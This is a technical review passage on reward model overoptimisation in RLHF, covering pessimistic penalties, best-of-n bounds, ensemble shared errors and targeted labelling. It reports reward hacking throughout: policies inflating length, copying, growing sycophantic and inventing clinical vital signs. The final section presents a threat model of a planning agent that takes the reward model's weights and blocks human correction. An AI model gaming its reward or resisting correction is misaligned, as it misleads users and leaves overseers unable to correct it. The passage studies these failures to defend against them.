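The pessimistic alternative keeps a confidence set of all weights reasonably consistent with the data, and picks the policy whose lowest reward across the set is highest. One comparison cannot rule out a first weight of −1.5, so A and B might be very bad. The 10,000 comparisons fix the second weight to within about 0.04, which puts D ahead. Nobody compared D with anything, but it differs from C only in the feature that separates A from B.

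With high probability, the pessimistic policy loses at most

2f · √(gᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ g)

relative to any other policy. Here g is that other policy's average features minus those of a reference, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference in features between the two responses. The small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible, and f is the radius of the confidence set, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The proof splits the loss much as Jin and colleagues did, so the result depends on how well the data covers one good policy and not on the others. AdvPO later used a penalty of nearly the same form.

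### Small average error and large regret

The linear form lets comparisons of A and B settle the value of D. In a summary of a paper for the 2025 ICML conference, Lukas Fluri and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any reward function. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They measure the reward model's error as its average on the training distribution, divided by the range of true rewards. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with average error up to ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

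Any distribution that includes every possible response is safe if ε is small enough. But for a single prompt, their bound requires

ε < L · (probability of the rarest response) / √2,

and they show that it cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a billion and L is 0.1, the average error must be below 7 × 10⁻¹¹. No realistic amount of training would achieve that.

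For a fixed ε, the distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only responses with a total training probability below ε. A reward model can give those responses the top score and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is then below ε, and the bad policy maximises it. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers labelled as bad, but few or none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could overrate that style with almost no increase in training error. If there are at least 1/ε such styles (a hundred for ε = 0.01) with no responses in common, every training distribution is unsafe, because at least one style must have a probability of ε or less.

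A fixed-weight penalty for leaving the starting policy does not rule out the failure. The error on the rare responses can be large enough to outweigh the penalty, though those responses must then be even rarer to keep the average error below ε.

Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single adversarial reward model makes it so, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and a real reward model that penalises bomb instructions in ten languages will probably penalise them in an eleventh. The researchers call their results weak evidence that basic alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and leave open how many practical failures have this cause.

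### Why a KL penalty is only a partial substitute

Zhu and colleagues note that their pessimistic algorithm may be impossible to run directly on a neural network. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can have a similar effect, but later proofs show that one such penalty, the KL penalty, does so only under some conditions.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−st) for every positive s. They proved that if the scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a policy's quality is close to that of the starting policy despite its high score.

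The construction raises the chance of a score above a large threshold t to 10/t and changes nothing else about how the policy behaves. The average score rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy-tailed score and for one with an exponential tail.

| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence if the old chance was 1/t³ | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) |
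|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, extreme scores are common enough that making them slightly more common incurs almost no penalty, whereas with the exponential tail the penalty never falls much below 10.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually produces policies of arbitrarily high quality. To see which case is more realistic, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the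 time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These reward models therefore did not seem to have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. Strictly speaking, a reward model with bounded scores cannot have them, and training might not find the exploiting policy even if it existed. But Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, so the reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, does not strictly apply either. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

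A different penalty tracks the possible damage more closely. Write π(y) and π₀(y) for the probabilities that the new and starting policies give to response y, and define the coverage coefficient

C = average under π of π(y)/π₀(y).

If π always gives one of the responses in the best 1% of the starting policy's output, in their original proportions, C is 100. Let ε² now stand for the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

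average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²).

So C limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. The chi-squared divergence between the policies is (C − 1)/2. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that penalising this divergence gives a pessimistic guarantee. In the three rows of the table, C for the heavy-tailed score rises from about 10,000 to 100,000 to 100 million, while the KL divergence falls. The protection still requires ε² to be finite, which rules out the heaviest tails.

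Huang, Zhan and colleagues ask whether overoptimisation happens because the comparisons contain too little information for any method, or because existing methods use the information badly. Their theorem supports the second explanation when the data covers at least one good policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the data only needs to cover that policy, whereas a method that simply maximises the fitted reward generally needs the data to cover every policy it might choose.

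### The limits of best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how the risk grows with the number of samples. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, and measure regret relative to any comparison policy, whose coverage coefficient is C. Once n is large enough, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²).

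The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises with n because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before. Its own coverage coefficient is therefore at most n, so the inequality above limits the exploited error to √(n · ε²).

This growth can occur. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one response in 400 is worthless but scores 1, while the reward model is right about all the others and scores them below 1. Then ε² is 1/400, so ε is 0.05. Best-of-400 returns a worthless response 63% of the time. If the same ε came from independent normal errors of equal size, the chosen response's score would be too high by at most about 0.15. The square root therefore describes errors concentrated in a few rare responses. Huang, Block and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, apart from logarithmic factors,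 so a better analysis could not remove the square root.

They also proved that every method has some problems on which its regret is at least √(C · ε²)/4. In general, best-of-n cannot match this even with the ideal n, because its regret can shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. For ε = 0.001, that means about 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does come close to the optimum if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the starting one.

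Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without training a new policy. It proceeds as follows:

- Draw n responses and score them.
- Find the threshold λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1.
- Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one accepted.

Suppose the starting policy's responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and β is 0.5. The threshold is 1.5, a response scoring 2 gets a weight of 1, and one scoring 3 gets a weight of 3, so 75% of the responses the method returns score 3. If the reward model also wrongly scores one response in a million at 20, that response gets a weight of 37, and the method returns it about 0.004% of the time. The best policy under a KL penalty with the same β would return it almost every time, because it weights responses by e^(score/β).

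With the right β, this method's regret is within a constant factor of the best possible for every sufficiently large n. Quality may still fall somewhat as n grows, but not below the level this bound guarantees.

In experiments, the pessimistic method did not always beat best-of-n. On GSM8K mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. These figures use the best β for each task, and many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that this is because every answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

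A KL penalty can also achieve the best possible rate if the reward model's errors are well behaved. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) add Gumbel noise to each score before choosing the highest. They add it to hide what individual raters said, but with many samples it also turns best-of-n into the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the method with the right amount of noise matches Huang, Block and colleagues' lower bound up to a constant. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the size of the noise.

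### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues add pessimism to DPO with a one-line change to its implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Their method, χPO, uses

β · (π(y)/π₀(y) + log(π(y)/π₀(y))).

With β = 1, if a response's implicit reward is 10 above the level at which its probability would stay the same, DPO makes the response about 22,000 times as likely, and χPO makes it about 9 times as likely. The χPO paper also covers a popular alternative that adds an imitation term to the DPO loss. Existing guarantees for that method assume that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of language models. The paper shows a case where the method fails without this assumption.

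χPO's guarantee assumes that the starting policy wrote the responses that raters compared. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

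Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a small adapter. It then corrects for differences in overall level between the policies, gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and rescales the results. Suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 15%, 25% and 20%, and another 80%, 5% and 1%. Averaging would favour the second response, but PEPO produces the first 15 times as often. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own. This takes longer when the policies disagree, so a faster version approximates the rule one token at a time.

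Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy and doesn't require information about where the responses came from. It did better than DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The proof covers only the tabular case, which has a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate value for each pair, while language models are constantly given prompts that are absent from any such list.

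### Which assumptions fail for language models

The linear theory applies to reward models whose features stay fixed while developers train only the last layer. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) present a pessimistic policy whose loss shrinks as 1/√T with T labels. They say their analysis applies most directly to reward models of this kind, and warn that the estimated reward may be systematically biased if the fixed features cannot express what people prefer.

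Developers usually train the earlier layers too, so the linear assumption fails for most large reward models. Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that does not shrink as the data grows. Whether a better bound exists was an open question.

Realisability is the broader assumption that some function the model can represent equals the true reward. It also requires that one true reward exists and that raters' choices follow it through the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues' evidence on disagreement between raters makes that doubtful. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success from coverage of one good policy alone if preferences do not come from a single score, for instance because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-of-n results avoid part of this problem because they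 allow any reward model, including a biased one, and require only its mean squared error.

That error is hard to measure, though, because random checks seldom find rare, overrated responses. If these make up one response in a million, a check of 10,000 responses will miss them all 99% of the time. The ideal β for InferenceTimePessimism and Jain and colleagues' ideal noise level both depend on ε and C, so developers have to tune these settings by experiment. The guarantees do not cover settings chosen this way.

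Coverage is the hardest assumption to satisfy for long responses. C is always at least e^KL, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound √(C · ε²) reaches 1, the largest possible difference in reward, when C is 100. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for any comparison policy with a KL divergence above 4.6, a value that best-of-1,000 can exceed. It only guarantees results close to those of policies near the starting one, not larger improvements.

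Coverage can be far better when measured in features, as with response D, but only if the features are right. A coefficient based on probabilities does not rely on features, so it leaves out everything a reward model learns about one response from another. Real reward models generalise imperfectly, somewhere between these two extremes, and none of these theorems describes them well.

### Choosing which responses to label

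If random checks miss the important errors, developers can look for them where optimisation would lead. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who has a cheap judge and can afford a few expert labels with which to correct it. They assume that training reaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ, the regret is at most

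(1/2β) · (coverage factor) · (variance under ρ of the corrected judge's remaining error).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy that optimisation might produce to its probability under ρ. It is very large if an optimised policy gives high probability to responses that are extremely rare under ρ.

Envelope sampling chooses ρ to minimise the worst-case coverage factor. It assigns each response the highest probability that the response would have under a policy optimised for any reward function within a set distance of the judge, then rescales these values to sum to one. In practice, the developer samples from a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge and keeps its rarer responses with higher probability.

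Envelope sampling can require far fewer labels than sampling from the starting policy. Suppose the judge overrates K bad responses, and the starting policy produces one of them with total probability q. If each label corrects only its own response, fixing the judge takes on the order of (K/q) · log K labels when sampling from the starting policy. Envelope sampling takes on the order of K · log K, and no other way of choosing responses can do substantially better.

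One experiment used a model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so the optimised policy could be calculated exactly. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised the rate at which the model agreed with the user from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, the rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope samples it fell to 2.1%.

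In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the figure was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the starting policy and 1.0% when they were envelope samples. Overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with samples from the starting policy, but was almost unchanged at 0.658 with envelope samples.

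The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically cannot verify this. The expert labels in the clinical test came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because physicians could not review thousands of notes. If Terra and the judge had overrated the same kind of note, the labels would have repeated the error, whichever notes the researchers chose.

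## Errors that every reward model shares, and the need for outside evidence

In 2022 researchers tested how well disagreement between language reward models tracks their errors, and found that it does so poorly. If models fitted to the same judgements reliably disagreed wherever they were wrong, a developer could find most errors by comparing scores, and would rely less on expensive expert labels.

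### Disagreement as a guide to error

Gleave and Irving used the human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). Every member of their ensembles started from the same pretrained language model, with a new last layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons. They used an ensemble to select 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons for training. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that seemed most informative.

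They tried several ways of picking that comparison, including choosing the one with predicted odds closest to even and the one on which the members' predictions varied most. None was clearly more accurate than choosing at random. By their count, a similar method had helped on about three quarters of Christiano and colleagues' robot and game tasks.

The disagreement might not have been the problem, since the comparisons could all have been about equally informative. To check, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on all the data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, so that they could compare the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36, with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. If we guess that the ensemble is more wrong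 about whichever of two pairs its members disagree on more, we will be right roughly 62% of the time.

The same models were well calibrated on average, so when they gave a summary an 80% chance of winning, it won about 80% of the time. A model can therefore be well calibrated over a whole dataset even if its uncertainty doesn't show which of its predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but this also keeps the ensemble members similar to each other. Their test covered only summaries, and the ensemble could choose only from existing pairs, so it may understate how useful disagreement can be. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained models disagree more, which supports this explanation, although separate pretraining did not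 solve the problem.

### Failures that survived an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining, and found five ways in which the outputs had drifted from the human data.

| Task | Change in the policy's output | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists |
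| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the original post doubled | Preferred summaries overlapped slightly more |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became much shorter | Labels covered only whether one text follows from another |
| Factual summaries | Numbers largely disappeared | As above |

Policies trained against the individual reward models developed the same behaviours, although lists reached 50% for only three of the five. All five models gave higher scores to the same features, so taking the minimum of their scores would probably not have helped.

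The growth in length shows how models can extrapolate in the same way. Suppose raters mildly prefer longer summaries within the range they have seen, and five reward models learn that each extra word adds 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between models. For a summary 30 words longer than usual, the predicted gain is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For one 300 words longer, it is 15 with a standard deviation of 3. Both the predicted gain and the disagreement are ten times larger, so subtracting two standard deviations still leaves the longer summary far ahead. If raters actually lose patience after 50 extra words, all five models have missed it.

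A variance penalty eventually stops the growth, because variance increases with the square of the distance. With w extra words and a penalty weight of λ, the penalised score is 0.05w − 0.0001λw², which peaks at w = 250/λ. For λ = 0.5, that is 500 extra words. This stopping point depends on the penalty weight and the spread between the models, not on how much text raters will tolerate.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles often measure uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation can take a policy. They expect the same weakness in other methods that don't account for distance from the data, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

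The lists are harder to explain, because raters showed no overall preference for them. The reward models may have learned to reward something that tends to accompany lists, such as clear organisation, or their shared architecture and pretraining data may have biased them all towards lists, but the overall percentages are not enough to tell which.

### Missing data and faulty judgements

More comparisons would probably have corrected the reward model's scores for long summaries. If raters had judged summaries twice the usual length, they would have rejected many of them, and the fitted score would have stopped rising with length.

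More labels of the same kind would not have brought back the numbers, because the labels were accurate but measured only part of what makes a summary good. "The company's profits rose" follows from an article that says profits rose by 12.4%, so even a reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would give the vague sentence full marks. A specific figure can be wrong, so the policy can earn a higher reward by leaving it out.

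Let q be the quality people actually want, r_J the score that perfectly describes the judgements collected, and r̂ the fitted score. The total error is

r̂ − q = (r̂ − r_J) + (r_J − q).

Missing data contributes to the first bracket and faulty judgements to the second. A posterior fitted to the comparisons describes only uncertainty about r_J. As comparisons accumulate, the first bracket shrinks and the plausible functions converge, even if r_J is far from q.

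Suppose hurried raters treat copied summaries as if they were 1 point better than equally good original ones. They will prefer the copied version 73% of the time. After 100 such comparisons, the Laplace approximation estimates the gap in reward as about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.23. After 10,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.02. The true gap is 0, so the extra data only reduces the reward model's uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

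Something like this may explain why Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy learned to copy. Gleave and Irving report that the team attributed the copying to time pressure on the raters. Stiennon and colleagues then improved how they collected judgements, and after fewer than 100,000 comparisons their policy wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones.

A developer can sometimes tell whether missing data or faulty judgements caused an error by showing the original raters a suspicious response that the reward model scores highly. If the raters reject it, the data was missing. If they like it but someone with more time or expertise does not, their judgements were faulty, and more labels from them will not help.

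### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what averaging can and cannot remove. They write the score that model j gives a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where b_j is the model's constant offset for the prompt and e_j is an error that varies between responses. Suppose there are J models whose errors all have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The error of the mean score then has variance σ²/J_eff, where

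J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective size of an ensemble is the number of models with independent errors that would perform as well. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models have an effective size of 1.7 and a hundred have 1.98. At that correlation, no ensemble can exceed 2. In one set of tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four models had an effective size of about 1.5.

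Disagreement between the models is little help in estimating this limit. We can split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and an independent part u_j. For J models, the error of the mean has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The average disagreement, measured as the variance between the scores, is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on the shared part. The table compares two ensembles of five models with the same total error variance and no difference in their offsets.

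| Ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A developer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would choose ensemble B, although the typical error of its mean score is about twice as large.

A better statistic computed from the same scores would not solve the problem. Let h be any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates, and define

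q′ = q + h and e′_j = e_j − h.

Then q′ + b_j + e′_j = q + b_j + e_j = r_j, so every model gives every response the same score in both cases. But true quality differs by h, and so does the shared error. No calculation that uses only the scores can determine which case is real. For example, if all five models score lists 1 point higher than other answers, lists may be 1 point better or all five models may overrate them by 1 point. To decide between these, we need evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

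### How much search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far search can inflate a score. Let z be the error of the mean score, after removing the constant offset, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every t. For K candidates, e^(t · max z) is no larger than the sum of the K separate exponentials, so its average is at most K · e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

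average of max z ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2,

and the best choice of t makes the right-hand side √(2v log K). The error of the chosen response cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so this also bounds the average overstatement of its score. The average loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice as large.

With σ = 1 and 100 candidates, the bound on the overstatement is 3.0 for a single model, 2.4 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.4 for five independent models. With 10,000 candidates, the bounds are 4.3, 3.3 and 1.9. Squaring the number of candidates raises the bound by only 41%.

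This growth is much slower than the √n growth in Huang, Block and colleagues' bound for best-of-n, because that bound allows a few rare responses to have enormous errors. Afrin and Shihab's assumption limits such errors, but a developer who has never seen the rare responses cannot easily know how large v must be to cover them. The result extends to searches that react to earlier scores only if the assumption still holds given everything the search has already found. Training can violate that condition by moving the policy towards responses with unusually large errors.

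### Testing five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested five automated judges on GSM8K mathematics problems, whose exact answers provide outside evidence of quality. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and about 3% of them were correct. In the final test, 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across the five judges gave a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 9 for a single judge chosen beforehand as the best. Using the minimum score, the uncertainty penalty or a weighting based on correlations between the judges' errors gave 13 each. These differences are far too small to rank the rules.

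To separate the effect of ensemble size from the quality of particular judges, the study compared all five judges together with the average result for a judge used alone. Using all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overstatement of the winning score by 0.107 on the judges' common scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Averaging therefore clearly reduced the overstatement but improved the choices only slightly. The test covered one task and one weak model, so the figures may not hold for others.

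Most tasks have no answer key, so a developer might instead compare the ensemble with a separate judge, but that judge's own errors distort the measurement. If its error has variance τ², subtracting its score from every model's score adds τ² to the apparent shared error. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this. When the developer subtracts each judge's scores separately and multiplies the two sets of differences together, the judges' errors cancel on average. Such judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key and where the judges therefore tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

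### Fresh labels for each new policy

The most direct way to get outside evidence is to label the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies how best to do this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main tests, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

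The gap between the fitted and gold scores narrowed with each round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original version in each round, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

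Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, better than keeping only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles of past reward models did nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

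The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the progress made in earlier rounds. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though its reward models had seen newer data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which can persist even when fresh labels correct the reward model.

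The full distributions of fitted and gold scores diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point. A small gap between the average scores can therefore hide errors among the highest-scoring responses.

Like other experiments with a gold model, these don't include errors in human judgement. If hurried raters supplied the labels, the reward model would learn their mistakes more accurately with each round. Labelling time is another limit. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work.

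### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Developers can reserve compute-intensive judgements for the cases where the reward model seems least reliable. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes two responses and predicts the gap between their scores. Because it predicts the gap directly, an arbitrary offset in the scores can't be mistaken for uncertainty. When the model is uncertain about a pair, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that writes out its reasoning before judging.

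The uncertainty measure is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where φ contains the features of the pair, Σ is the approximate posterior covariance of the last layer's weights and λ is a scaling factor. This extends the Laplace formula for a reward model with a linear last layer. Xu and colleagues also constrain the earlier layers so that distances between features better reflect differences between inputs, which makes it less likely that a strange response will look familiar to the last layer. They divide the predicted gap by u, so unfamiliar pairs get less extreme predictions.

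The system consults the judge when the epistemic uncertainty u is high, regardless of the size of the predicted gap, because outside evidence can reduce this uncertainty but not genuine disagreement between raters.

The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch reward models that favour attractive style over correct content.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
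|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge achieved 69% of the improvement from sending them all. The uncertainty measure identified pairs on which the judge could help, but it missed many others. On the hardest pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style, the reward model alone was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs raised this to 65.3%, still well below the judge's own 78.9%.

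When Xu and colleagues used the system to train policies, the benefit was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a strong model compares answers to difficult prompts, the policy trained without the judge had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to the judge raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. The judge also slows training. Evaluating RM-Bench took about 9 minutes with the reward model alone and 50 minutes with 44% of the pairs sent to the judge.

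Confident errors never reach the stronger judge, so this method catches only the errors that its uncertainty estimate flags. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that a cheap AI judge that can ask for guidance must be able to recognise when it is uncertain. The paper notes that training a model directly to predict the target judgements encourages calibrated uncertainty, but that judges built from general language models report their uncertainty unreliably. The stronger judge can also be wrong. If it favours the same features as the reward model, its agreement adds little evidence, and the argument about shared errors applies to the two together.

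### Searching for mis-scored responses

Developers can also search for errors without relying on the reward model's uncertainty. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which looks for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts from a policy trained on the human preferences. At each step the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks one that lowers the reward model's score while trying to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards higher scores.

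REFORM does this for the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model already fits best. It keeps a generated response only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the original comparison. It then adds the correctly ranked pair to the training data and trains a new reward model. For one dataset, this increased the number of comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790.

Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting those words in capitals. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered test pairs, the new models scored 62.7% on one dataset and 67.0% on the other, compared with 63.3% and 68.8% for the originals. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the new models got three fewer pairs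 right on the first and nine fewer on the second. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as those trained with the originals, and no more harmful.

Conservative objective models, the method for design problems, also search for inputs with high predicted scores, but they lower those scores without evidence of whether the designs are good. REFORM goes further and labels one response as better. It bases that label on how the response was generated, and no person checks it before retraining. Both policies learned from the same preferences as the reward model, so if raters wrongly favoured confident answers, the supposedly good policy would too. REFORM can therefore repair gaps in what the reward model learned, but it is poorly suited to correcting raters' faulty judgements. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the generated responses, and warn that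 no search over text is likely to find every failure.

Envelope sampling combines a search with outside labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe one clinical visit in which the doctor called the patient's vital signs "completely normal" without giving numbers. The generated note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented values. The uncorrected judge gave the note 18 out of 18.

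In one training run, 15 of 64 notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the judge received no correction. The count was 13 after correction with the starting policy's typical notes and zero after correction with envelope samples. Both sets of labels led to new criteria that discouraged invention. But the criteria based on typical notes usually still gave partial credit for a category that contained a false claim, while those based on envelope samples gave no points for vital signs if the numbers were made up.

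Iterated training labels the optimised policy's own responses, which is closer to envelope sampling but can still miss errors. Suppose a judge overrates one kind of bad response by 4 points and another by 2, and the two are otherwise equally good and equally common under the starting policy. With a KL penalty of weight 0.5, the optimised policy produces the first kind e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the second. A hundred labels on these bad responses will include about two of the second kind, which the policy may exploit once the first error is corrected. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that envelope sampling's extra weight on rarer responses was necessary when a judge overrated several kinds of response to different degrees.

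### Policies that plan

All these remedies assume that people can see an error before it does serious harm. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this assumption may fail for a system that can plan. Jenner supposes that the true reward is perfect but too expensive to use throughout training, so developers fit a reward model and keep correcting it with new labels. A capable agent might work out which situations the current reward model scores highest without having been in them. In one example, the agent gains access to the reward model's weights, uses them to search for the highest-scoring situations, and then looks for actions that would bring one about.

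Similarly, when researchers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog", the result does not look like a dog to people. If an agent's first attempt at a plan optimised in this way causes a disaster, labels collected afterwards come too late. The agent might also foresee that people will correct the reward model, and prevent them, because the correction would lead to outcomes that the current model scores poorly.

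One reply is that more capable reward models may generalise well enough that the situations they score highest are good. Jenner considers this possible but says it would require a lot, because the reward model would have to be reliable in every situation the agent could bring about, including those far from its training data.

Another reply is to penalise unfamiliar outcomes. This looks more achievable than building a perfect reward model, because recognising that something is new should be easier than judging whether it is good. But the agent would then have a reason to prevent beneficial changes too, and it might find outcomes that the detector wrongly treats as familiar. Jenner also doubts that replacing the single reward model with a distribution over reward functions would help. If every function in the distribution overrates some outcome, maximising the mean does not fix the error,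 and optimising for the worst case again discourages anything unfamiliar.

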